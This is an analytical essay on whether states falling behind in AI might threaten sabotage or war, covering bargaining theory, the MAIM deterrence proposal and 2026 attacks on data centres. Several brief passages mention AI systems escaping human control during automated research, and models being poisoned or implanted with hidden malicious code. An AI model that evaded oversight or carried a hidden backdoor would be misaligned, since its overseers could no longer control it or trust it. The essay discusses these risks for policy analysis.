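# Threats and Alternatives Open to States Falling Behind in Advanced AI

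## Why a state falling behind in AI might threaten war

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Several American companies say they are trying to build it, and Chinese developers are their nearest competitors. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons. If one state neared a decisive lead in AI, could a nuclear-armed rival still use threats to avoid falling behind? The rival might threaten to sabotage the leader's computers, strike its data centres, or even escalate to nuclear weapons.

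The risk of war depends heavily on how fast a lead in AI could grow. If each generation of AI speeds up the research that produces the next, progress could keep accelerating, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. It could end in superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say the early stages are arguably already visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI engineers. They also cite sceptics, who expect procurement, production and adoption to slow the effects. If the sceptics are wrong, a state's small early lead could become a very large one.

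The most extreme lead is a decisive strategic advantage, which would let one state get its way against all others and keep that position. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) are not at all sure that this is possible. The leading state (the one ahead in advanced AI) would have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to below the level it finds unbearable. Nuclear powers have built forces to prevent this. They want a second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, and they try to protect it against counterforce, an attack aimed at destroying or disabling those weapons. Whether such forces would survive an AI lead is disputed, but a lagging state (a rival that fears ending up behind) acts on what it believes. Its worst fear is what Patell and Guest call "trampling", in which the leader uses its advantage to threaten the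 lagging state's survival. They write that a government that took this seriously could consider a risk of nuclear war worth accepting.

### Stopping a programme that is already running

People usually discuss nuclear threats as deterrence, which means using a threat to stop a rival from doing something it has not yet done. A demand that a rival shut down its AI programme is closer to compellence, which means using a threat to make a rival stop or reverse something it is already doing. Schelling introduced the term in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. The two differ in who has to act. A state trying to deter can lay a minefield and wait, ideally indefinitely, while a state trying to compel has to start something painful, or commit itself to starting, and continue until the other side complies.

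The AI case shows why this is harder. The leader can carry on training its models, so the lagging state has to make the first overt move and set a deadline. If the deadline is too short, the leader can't comply, but a long one removes the pressure to comply and may give the leader time to gain the very advantage at issue. The lagging state must also decide what to demand. Schelling noticed that "at all" is a clear enough answer to "how much must we stop?" when the activity is spy flights, or fishing inside a twelve-mile limit, but a poor one for subversion, which is complex, ill defined and hard to observe. AI research is probably more like subversion. A government can demand that a particular data centre shut down, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a country's researchers, and the AI agents working for them, to stop looking for better algorithms.

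The leading state also has to gain something by complying. Before it halts its largest training runs, it must believe that doing so will end the pressure and that its rival won't soon return with more demands. The lagging state, meanwhile, wants years of abstention, which no single act can deliver during a crisis. Schelling thought that a state making this sort of demand would need a pledge, some kind of hostage, or a threat that it could resume. Complying would also mean submitting in public, because a government that closes its best laboratories under an ultimatum can't claim, as it could after heeding a deterrent threat, that it never meant to cross the line. The humiliation gives it another reason to refuse.

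Compellence is still possible, and the line between it and deterrence is blurry. In 1962 American warnings failed to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and President Kennedy then had to get them removed. Schelling admired the naval blockade because it recovered some of the advantages of deterrence. Once the ships were in position, the navy could wait, and Moscow had the last clear chance to avoid a collision. A lagging state could try something similar by announcing that it would respond to one identifiable step, such as a training run above a certain size. The leading state would then have to decide whether to take that step. This works only if the announcement comes before the leading state has taken it.

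### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

A threat of war is credible only if the state making it might choose war or stumble into it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why it is puzzling that a rational government would choose war. Fighting harms both sides. If two states are evenly matched and war would do each of them harm worth a tenth of the prize, any division between 40–60 and 60–40 leaves both better off than fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show what prevents the two states from reaching a bargain they would both prefer, not just that one side expects to gain more from war than it would lose.

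One of the three logically coherent explanations Fearon found for war is that leaders have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff. On the eve of the 1904 war, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, provided Japan attacked at once. Japan's leaders had better intelligence and a better idea of how good their army had become, but they couldn't use this to persuade the Russians. Russia would have discounted mere announcements, and an explanation detailed enough to be convincing would have revealed Japan's plan. A state with a secret AI-enabled weapon would face much the same difficulty.

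States might also fight because they cannot divide the thing in dispute. Fearon gives the example of which prince should sit on a throne, but doubts that many disputes are like this, since states can usually add side-payments or take turns. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that indivisibility isn't a separate explanation for war. Two states that can't split a prize could still draw lots for it, with odds that match their chances of winning a war, and avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser of the draw might refuse to honour the result.

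That is an example of the remaining explanation, the commitment problem. In the version that matters most for AI, a bargain fails because the side growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep the terms later. This problem underlies preventive attack, in which a state uses force now because it expects the balance of power to shift against it, even though no enemy attack is imminent.

A state pre-empts, by contrast, when it thinks an attack is coming and that whoever strikes first will do much better. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live quietly than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. In his formal model, no peace can hold without outside enforcement if striking first rather than second raises a state's odds of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Fearon doubted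 that this extreme case has ever occurred, even in July 1914, and thought preventive motives were more common and important.

A state in an AI race might have both motives. It might dislike the terms it expects to live under in ten years and also fear that next year's systems will let the leader find and destroy its missiles. Powell shows that the same mechanism drives both, because a state that holds its fire gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a shift of power.

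### Why a promise to share later may fail

Suppose the leading state tries to avert war by promising that, once its AI systems are built, it will share the wealth and leave everyone's borders alone. Fearon argues that the lagging state still has a reason to fight, even if neither side is lying and each understands the other's motives perfectly. Once the leader is stronger, it can demand more, and the lagging state will agree because fighting would by then be even worse. Both sides can foresee this, so the lagging state fights out of fear of "the peace it will have to accept", whether or not it expects an invasion.

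Fearon's example is Russia before the First World War, whose growing military power German leaders feared. Russia might have liked to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary, but the promise was so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. A stronger Russia could have pressed a little harder each year, and Austria would have had to accept it. The declining state also has a commitment problem, though people mention it less often. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than give in, its bargaining position would not collapse, and it would not need to fight today.

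Powell turned this into a general condition. Two states divide a stream of benefits. Write B for the value of the whole stream and δ for the discount factor, the weight that both put on next period's benefits relative to today's. Let M be what the rising state could secure for itself next period by force. The most it can credibly offer its rival today is then

1 + δ(B − M)

The 1 is everything the two states can divide in the present period. The rest is what the rival would still get later if the rising state used its new strength to the full. A promise of more would be empty, because the rising state would be promising to accept less than it could take. If the rival can get more than this sum by fighting now, it fights. In Powell's summary, shifts of power cause war when they are both large and rapid.

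A decisive strategic advantage would be about as large a shift in power as one can imagine. Patell and Guest add two difficulties for a leading state that sincerely wants to reassure others. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a state's behavior under today's constraints may reveal little about how it would behave with hardly any, and a financial penalty that looks enormous now could be trivial to an economy that AI has transformed. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. Officials leave office, and those who stay may find dominance more attractive once it is within reach. There are ways to make a leading state's promises more believable, but some depend on technology that does not exist yet.

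### An illustration with invented numbers

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, two states divide a prize worth 1 every year, and both value next year's prize at nine-tenths of this year's. This year's prize is therefore worth 1 and all later prizes together are worth 9, for a total of 10. Today the states are evenly matched, so the lagging state would win a war with probability 0.5, and the winner would take the full 10. Next year the leader's AI matures, and from then on the lagging state can hold only 5% of each prize.

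While the leader is still vulnerable, it has every reason to make its best offer. It can hand over all of this year's prize, worth 1. It can also promise any share of later prizes, but the lagging state will believe only in the 5% it could hold anyway, worth 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. The best credible offer is therefore worth 1.45. War now is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, minus the losses from fighting, so the lagging state gains by fighting if those losses are below 3.55.

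A permanent even split would give each side 5 without a war, and both would prefer that to fighting, but they have no way to enforce it.

Suppose instead that, after the leader's breakthrough, nuclear forces still protect the lagging state well enough for it to keep a 40% share. The best credible offer rises to 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.6, so war is better for the lagging state only if its losses from fighting are below 0.4. It's hard to think of a war between nuclear powers with losses that small. The leader's intentions and the odds in a war fought today are the same in both cases.

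The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. Suppose the lagging state falls from 50% to the same 5%, but over nine years, losing five points a year, with its odds of winning a war falling in step. In the first year the leader can credibly offer 1 + 0.45 × 9 = 5.05, which is more than the lagging state could expect from war even if fighting cost nothing. In every later year, too, the loss is small enough for the leader to make up for out of the current prize. This is one reason the debate over an intelligence explosion bears directly on the risk of war. If AI power accrues gradually, the two sides can keep renegotiating, and the lagging state may decline a long way without ever being better off fighting.

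War would be harder to choose than the example suggests. In a simple version of Powell's model, both states are very patient and fighting destroys a fraction d of everything in dispute. War is then worthwhile for the declining side only if Δ(1 − d) is greater than d, where Δ is the rise in its rival's chance of winning. If the two sides start with even odds, that chance can rise by at most one half, so once fighting destroys a third of what is in dispute, even a shift to certain defeat would not make war worth choosing. A full nuclear exchange would surely destroy more than a third. On this logic, a lagging state with a great deal to lose should never decide to start one, and the leading state knows this.

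### Running a risk of war

A state that would never choose to start a war may still be willing to risk one. Brinkmanship means pressing a rival by raising a shared risk of war that neither side fully controls. Arms Control Wonk (2017) credits the word to Adlai Stevenson, who coined it after Secretary of State John Foster Dulles described going "to the brink" in a magazine interview. The theory owes most to *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960), which includes a chapter titled "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". A threat to deliberately start a nuclear war over a rival's AI programme is hard to believe, because carrying it out would ruin the state that made it. A threat to put forces on alert, or to sabotage a data centre and dare the owner to respond, is easier to believe, because a government can survive each of these steps and might well take it.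 The danger is that an accident, a misreading or a frightened commander could then turn the crisis into a war that neither government ordered.

In the invented example, let war cost the lagging state 20, twice the value of everything in dispute. A chosen war is then worth 5 − 20 = −15, far worse than the leader's offer of 1.45. Suppose instead that the lagging state starts a crisis that carries a probability r of war, and that the leader gives way if war does not come, restoring the even split worth 5. The crisis is worth

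5(1 − r) + (5 − 20)r = 5 − 20r

to the lagging state, which is more than 1.45 whenever r is below 0.1775. So a state that would reject a certain war without a second thought gains by running any risk of war below about 18%. The limit falls quickly as the later share rises.

| Later share of the lagging state | Leader's best credible offer | Chosen war pays if it costs less than | Highest risk worth running (war costs 20, leader yields) |
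|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.45 | 3.55 | about 18% |
| 20% | 2.80 | 2.20 | 11% |
| 40% | 4.60 | 0.40 | 2% |

This result depends mostly on the assumption that the leader yields. If the leader yields only half the time, and otherwise holds firm and leaves the lagging state with 1.45, the highest risk of war worth running drops to just under 10%. If the leader never yields, the lagging state gains nothing by running any risk. The leader also has reason to hold firm, because by yielding it loses the same 3.55 that the lagging state gains. If the leader would also lose 20 in a war, it should accept a risk of up to about 15% if that would make the lagging state back down. Both sides then have reason to stay in the crisis and wait for the other to back down, and these calculations can't predict which of them will.

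Another assumption is that the concession lasts. A leader that halts its programme in a crisis may restart it a year later. The lagging state then gets half of one prize and 5% of the rest, worth 0.95 in all, which is less than it could have had by taking the original offer. The commitment problem that made the lagging state desperate would therefore also undermine any concession it won. It could start another crisis, but three crises with an 8% chance of war each carry a combined risk of about 22%, which is over the limit. The calculation also assumes that a government can tell an 8% risk from a 25% one during a crisis and that it weighs a catastrophe at its expected value, though real governments probably do neither.

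History gives some support to distinguishing between choosing war and risking it. Fearon thinks the preventive motive made leaders in Berlin much more willing to run a serious risk of war, though it did not by itself produce the First World War. Those leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the July crisis that Russia would accept Austria's demands, but it did not. On AI, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. They add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction or conclude that an attack would not eliminate the rival's programme. Yet they think either state might risk nuclear war, as Washington did over Cuba, rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's leading systems were evidently going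 through an intelligence explosion.

### Fearon's framework applied to rapid AI progress

Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* considers how an AI takeoff would affect each of Fearon's mechanisms. A takeoff is a period in which AI automates scientific and technological research, so that military technology also changes much faster than it does now. The essay contains no data. It starts with a rough argument from ignorance that a disruption this large might as easily cut the yearly risk of nuclear war tenfold as raise it tenfold. Because the risk seems fairly low today, a rise could do far more harm than a cut would do good.

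Cotton-Barratt points out that states keep their commitments in large part because they deal with each other repeatedly. A state that breaks the rules can expect sanctions, and one that starts a nuclear war can expect a nuclear reply. An actor far enough ahead might remove that penalty by taking control in a way that left nobody able to respond, and rivals who saw this coming might decide to fight first. Cotton-Barratt also expects private information to become more of a problem. When technology moves quickly, secrets about a state's own progress are worth more, and a state that believes it has an edge can't demonstrate it on a small scale without helping its adversaries counter it. Like Fearon, Cotton-Barratt gives less weight to indivisible issues, but imagines a few new ones, such as a state that objects to anyone at all building powerful AI.

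It also covers wars that are bad for the states that fight them, which Fearon deliberately left out. Leaders under stress, facing weapons that did not exist a year earlier and with no precedent to learn from, could make large mistakes while acting in ways that look reasonable. A dictator might hope to rule through AI without needing other people's support, and so have one less reason to avoid an unpopular war. National pride might lead states to reject settlements that would make everyone safer but take away some sovereignty.

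Cotton-Barratt divides these reasons for war into two categories. Fundamental instability means that no peaceful arrangement exists that everyone has an interest in maintaining. Failure to navigate means that such an arrangement exists but leaders miss it through misjudgement, pride or lack of time. With the invented numbers, a sudden fall to 5% when war would do little damage is fundamental instability. If war breaks out even though the lagging state could have kept 40%, that is a failure to navigate.

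The essay regards failure to navigate as the easier of the two to reduce, and first suggests research to give decision-makers a shared and accurate picture of where they stand. That seems right for wars that come from confusion, but it may not help with preventive war. In Fearon's model, preventive war happens even though the two sides agree about relative power, and partly because they agree. Powell makes a similar point about Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. If the leading state really is about to leave everyone else behind, explaining this clearly to its rivals could make war come sooner.

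Another suggestion does address the commitment problem, at least in part. Cotton-Barratt wants early agreements on sharing the power that comes from AI as well as the benefits, arguing that many people and institutions value power for its own sake. Fearon's model gives a second reason to share power. The leader may later be unwilling to pay a promised income, but it could take less if it had transferred some of the sources of its strength. Fearon observed that a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength, since this may avert an attack. He also observed that the European powers did something like this when a state that had gained territory allowed the others compensating gains. In the example, such a transfer raises the later share from 5% towards 40%, but the leader would give up a good part of what it was racing for.

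AI might eventually provide the treaty enforcer that states now lack. Cotton-Barratt suggests that both sides might understand an AI system well enough to let it judge whether they are keeping a treaty and enforce it, and that automated inspectors could confirm a few key facts without exposing everything else. Cotton-Barratt concedes that nobody could trust such systems yet, and expects the risk of war to rise before they are ready. A lasting slowdown in AI progress would therefore help, if anyone could bring it about. Cotton-Barratt is more doubtful about temporary pauses, because some states might keep working in secret and progress might be even more explosive when it resumed. A pause could still be worthwhile if governments used the time to reach a common understanding of the strategic situation.

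## The case that threats of sabotage would hold rivals back

Short of war, a lagging state that doubts a leader's promises can damage the leader's AI programme or threaten to. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, built a theory of deterrence on that option and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, any state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that expectation should hold it back.

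The paper predicts that great powers will threaten one another's AI projects whether or not anyone plans for it. It recommends preserving this mutual vulnerability and making it safer, rather than trying to escape it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), treats the prediction and the recommendation separately. That seems right, since a reader could believe the prediction and reject the recommendation.

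### Why a great power might refuse to stay passive

Other states have reason to fear the leader's success. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument and answer its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers might soon have weapons that nobody else could match. They mention missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, but worry more about how fast such a state could keep inventing new ones. States tolerate most military imbalances, even harmful ones, but this one could let the leader dominate its rivals completely and perhaps undermine nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja write that American promises of peaceful use would not reassure Russia, which is another example of the commitment problem.

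Other states also have reason to fear that the leader will lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think the likeliest route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", AI research and development that runs without people, unlike today's AI-assisted research. A recursion could start an intelligence explosion. It would also mean giving AI systems wide freedom to design their successors with little human supervision, and the result might be beyond any government's control. Even the leader's allies would then be in danger. So even if the leader could prove that it would never threaten anyone, other states would still have reason to fear an accident.

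Hendrycks and Khoja expect that governments would see this in time and act on it. They point out that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI, and that military cyber units prepare attacks on rivals' technology even when the stakes are low. They also assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones. Norms could change too, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have called threats of sabotage coercive, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act.

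Most of this argument is reasoning from incentives. But Hendrycks and Khoja quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on how much automated research could speed up progress, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that a temporary lead might become a durable one. These statements are good evidence of what the companies expect, but weaker evidence of what a government in Beijing or Moscow believes or would risk.

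### The ladder from spying to wider war

The threatened response is a ladder, a series of actions that become more damaging and harder to conceal.

Espionage comes first, because a state has to know what it might want to stop. Spies might learn how advanced a project is and how far people still direct the research. They might also steal the model. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, are stored in files that a thief can copy, and a copy narrows the leader's advantage without breaking anything. For this reason, a defender of the paper, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's critique *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, counted such theft as arguably a kind of maiming attack.

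Covert cyber sabotage goes further and attempts to degrade a training run or spoil a model without revealing who did it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which describes a similar arrangement called "Threat of Sabotage", includes poisoning models among the options. Secrecy lets both governments avoid a public confrontation, but it also makes the attack a poor warning, because the victim may blame a software fault.

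In an open cyberattack, the attacker accepts that the rival will know about the attack, and may want it to know. The damage slows the project, and by acting openly the attacker shows the rival's government that it is prepared to go further. The next step is physical strikes on data centres, which would probably be on the rival's own territory and could kill people. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which supports this kind of deterrence, stresses that the proposal treats such strikes as a last resort.

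The most extreme threats are against targets that have nothing to do with AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that such threats involve a different kind of deterrence. Deterrence by denial persuades a rival that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades it that even success would leave it worse off. Sabotaging an AI project is mainly denial, whereas attacking a rival's wider economy or armed forces is punishment. Delaney's list of possible actions extends to nuclear weapons, though Delaney thinks China would be much less likely to take the extreme steps than the mild ones.

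Escalating in stages gives the leader chances to back down, and it lets the lagging state find out whether a mild measure is enough before trying a harsher one. It also makes compellence easier to begin, since the early steps can be small. MIRI adds that small steps can build a reputation for resolve. But each step may also provoke a response, so escalating in stages exposes both states to the risk of brinkmanship.

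### Measures to make sabotage less dangerous

Hendrycks and Khoja say that without preparation, the default is "unstructured preemption", in which each government guesses what the others will tolerate. Their proposals are meant to reduce the guesswork and limit the damage if a government does attack.

A government that declares an escalation ladder says in advance what sort of AI development would provoke it and how its response would grow. The leading state should then be less likely to mistake limited sabotage for the start of a general war. Hendrycks and Khoja would attach the heaviest threats to the riskiest methods, above all fully automated AI research, to give developers a reason to choose slower ones. They don't think every threshold has to be exact, and they expect continuing talks to clarify the vague ones.

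Putting data centres far from cities and from important military and civilian infrastructure would mean fewer deaths in a strike. The victim would also be less likely to mistake the strike for an attack on its population or armed forces. The attacker would have less to lose as well. This is intended, because a government is more likely to believe a threat that its rival could carry out without killing thousands of people.

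Transparency is supposed to prevent needless sabotage by letting states see when a rival's project is harmless. Governments might verify where advanced chips are, or use AI to help inspect data centres without relying entirely on spies. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that these checks would eventually support enforceable agreements. They argue that states won't hurry to accept inspection without pressure, which the threat of sabotage would provide.

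MIRI objects that this is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation unless it can observe its rival's project, but it is supposed to gain that access by making the threat. It could instead threaten other targets, such as AI projects that aren't dangerous or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival gave it access. MIRI says this seems unprecedented and that states would have reason to resist the blackmail. Espionage could partly solve the problem if it revealed enough to make the early threats believable.

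The least comfortable measure is to leave AI projects somewhat exposed. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity as an option for people who favour MAIM, because rivals who can hack a project have less need to attack it with missiles. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. But a government that left its projects exposed would risk the theft of perhaps its most valuable technology, and it would have to trust its rivals to leave theirs equally exposed.

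Someone who preferred an American lead to mutual vulnerability would reverse much of this advice. Delaney's suggestions for them include hardening data centres, investing in ways to spread training across sites, and promising severe retaliation for sabotage. Delaney says the choice between the two approaches depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to work out how to control superintelligence with or without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

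### How the logic differs from mutual assured destruction

The name invites comparison with nuclear deterrence, but the mechanism is different.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat would destroy | The attacker's society | The AI project, on the lower steps of the ladder |
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | Progress towards superintelligence |
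| Who uses force first | The state that breaks the peace | The state that feels threatened |
| What does the deterring | The prospect of retaliation | The prospect that the project will fail |
| What has to survive | Weapons to retaliate with | Rivals' ability to reach and damage the project |

Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and call it preemption. As Fearon and Powell use the terms, it is closer to preventive attack, because the leader isn't about to strike anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that superintelligence in a single state's hands is already an imminent threat to the others. The term "preemption" fits only if that is true.

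Wildeford and Delaney compared AI deterrence with nuclear deterrence. They identified seven conditions that make nuclear retaliation so likely that nobody wants to strike first, including a clear red line, warning of an attack, knowledge of who launched it and weapons that survive it. They judged that AI deterrence lacks some of these conditions and may lack others. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard because their scheme doesn't rely on retaliation or on the victim knowing who was responsible.

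The reply works for part of the list. Sabotage that ruins a training run sets the project back no matter who did it, and a saboteur acting in advance doesn't need forces that can survive a superintelligent first strike. Identity still matters when the saboteur wants a concession, because a leader that can't tell who is attacking it doesn't know whose terms to meet. Retaliation also matters, because the victim could strike back. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American nuclear policy document that said a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. A state considering sabotage therefore has to judge whether the victim's deterrent covers its data centres.

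Nuclear deterrence fails if anyone uses the weapons in earnest, but MAIM could involve repeated sabotage and still work, as long as no project succeeded. MAIM also wouldn't need to last as long. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

### Could sabotage stop a project?

All of this assumes that a determined state could seriously damage a frontier AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja think it could. Such projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. They also consider the supply chains for the best AI chips so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but that would take time and effort away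 from staying ahead.

Delaney adds that China might insert hidden malicious code into an American model, or merely claim that it had. A decisive advantage would depend on using AI for military purposes, so doubts about whether the model could be trusted might be as useful to China as damage to the hardware. Making the claim takes little effort, though a developer who found nothing after a long search might eventually ignore it.

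MIRI doubts that any of these methods could do more than delay a rival. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. Attacks that physically damage machines through their software have rarely reached all their targets. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. AI hardware may be more varied and belong to several organisations, and operators who spotted an attack could switch off the power. Missiles and drones would also have to reach enough of their targets.

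Some of MIRI's evidence comes from tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies in an imagined AI race. Players for the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both programmes continued more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which even unrestricted espionage, cyberwarfare or missile strikes halted AI development, though the essay acknowledges that the sample is limited. The results also depend on what the designers assume sabotage can do, so the games are better at showing how people might react to a delay than how long it would last.

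Whether computing power stays concentrated may matter more than any particular weapon. If a frontier model requires a few enormous sites, an attacker has only a few targets, each of which takes a long time to replace. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers could rebuild, move a training run elsewhere, divide it among many locations or retreat to protected underground sites. All of these options would take resources. Delaney, writing later, accepts that computing power is currently very centralised and that defending it would take enough time and money to give China a chance of catching up.

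A strike on a data centre destroys chips and power equipment, which reduces how many copies of a model the leader can run and how quickly it can train a successor. But the leader can keep the model's weights somewhere else, so sabotage should work better before a breakthrough than after one. Theft can help the lagging state close the gap at either stage, although Delaney notes that with fewer chips China might not be able to compete even if it had the same models.

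*Against racing to AGI* suggests that AI-driven progress in surveillance may make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If so, the less violent steps on the escalation ladder would stop working before the more violent ones.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Strikes on data centres were largely hypothetical when Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published their proposal, but after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iranian drones hit facilities of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing division, in the Gulf. The company said that drones had directly struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) describes structural damage, loss of power and further harm from the water used to fight the fires. A source told Reuters that the outage affected financial institutions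 (Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*).

The immediate disruption was nonetheless local. Amazon groups its data centres into 39 regions around the world, each with at least three separate zones, so that others can take over when one fails. Chan contrasts this with earlier software faults at AWS that caused outages worldwide. Mike Chapple, a professor of information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that losing a single site would matter little to Amazon, but that losing several in one zone could leave too little capacity to handle the work.

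The lasting damage was worse than the first reports suggested. About six months later, the Bahrain region was effectively offline, and AWS had given up on restoring data held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers had resumed operations in other regions using backups or data they could still reach. A later attack may have caused part of the continuing trouble. Cruise missiles struck the Bahrain site months after the drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. AWS was still replacing equipment and gave no date for finishing.

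Russia and Ukraine have also attacked each other's data centres. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones put three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet and cloud company, out of action in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The trade publication DCD reported in *Russian finance ministry data center struck by Ukrainian forces* that Ukraine also hit a data centre of the Russian finance ministry.

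These attacks support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are exposed. Data centres are large and hard to hide, and their fences and guards are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. Relatively cheap weapons put some of them out of use for half a year or more. A similar campaign might not stop a leading AI programme, however. AWS lost capacity in one part of the world while its customers moved elsewhere, and Amazon had committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly for new infrastructure. A state trying to stop the United States would have to damage far more of this capacity, much of it on American soil, and prevent its replacement.

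The motives were also different. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the American military, and Ukraine was responding to Russian strikes. All these states were already fighting. The top of the ladder would require bombing a data centre in peacetime to stop a nuclear-armed rival from building superintelligence, and nobody has done that yet.

Governments whose data centres come under attack start looking for ways to protect them, whereas MAIM depends on them staying vulnerable. Tom's Hardware reports that the Emirates are considering underground data centres. Russia's state-owned telecommunications company has raised the same idea with a mining company, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Spur Hasty Russian Plans For Underground Data Centers* (2026). *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed*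 (Cawley, 2026) reports that Russia is also looking at camouflage. These are only plans, and they don't refute the point that burying a huge, hot building is difficult.

### What a delay would be worth

If sabotage can only delay a project, does the threat still deter? A simple calculation shows why MIRI doubts it. Let V be what a state would gain by reaching superintelligence, c the cost of trying, s the chance that sabotage stops the project for good, and p any further punishment. Racing is better than halting whenever

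(1 − s)V > c + p

Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 100 to a state and it spends 10 on the attempt. Without further punishment, sabotage has to work more than 90% of the time to make racing not worthwhile. If the saboteur can also inflict punishment worth 40, that threshold falls to 50%. A state that can't rely on sabotage is therefore under pressure to threaten something more severe, and MIRI fears this drift from denial to punishment. The calculation also assumes that a state loses nothing by halting, which is reasonable only if its rival halts too. The proposal includes mutual restraint, and a state's threat would be much weaker if it sabotaged others while racing ahead itself.

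A risk-averse government could be easier to deter than the formula implies. MIRI grants that such a government might hold back from a project that would probably fail, even if the gamble looked good on average. But leaders who feared conquest by a superintelligent rival might become more willing to gamble.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the scheme can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The racer would have to spend money and time on protection. If it kept hardening its sites and rejecting inspection as the sabotage escalated, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. They are right about the burden of protection, but their point about intentions looks weaker after the events of 2026. Governments now have an ordinary reason to put data centres underground, so a rival that treated every bunker as a bid for dominance would misjudge some of them.

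They also argue that many objections to MAIM, such as poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs, are really objections to racing for superintelligence, which would create those dangers under any policy. That is fair if the alternative is an unrestrained race, but it doesn't show whether threats are better than reassurance, or whether adding threats to a race makes it more dangerous.

Sabotage can reduce the incentive for war if it keeps the leader's advantage growing slowly, which would leave time for renegotiation. In the earlier invented example, war was tempting when the decline was sudden but not when it was gradual. If sabotage only delays a sudden jump by six months, the lagging state will still face that jump unless it uses the time to catch up or secure an agreement.

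MIRI proposes intervening much earlier, with red lines around making advanced chips or concentrating computing power in data centres, before anyone has an AI system capable of doing the research itself. Monitoring would be more practical at that stage, and a delay would leave a wider margin for error. However, everyone would wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI. The proposal would also demand more of governments, which would have to restrain an industry before it had produced what they feared.

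### Delaney's estimate

Delaney turned the forecast into three premises and gave each a rough probability. For simplicity, the United States is the leader and China is the state that threatens sabotage.

1. China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China will sabotage American AI, with enough effect to delay it by at least six months (about 60%).
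3. If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

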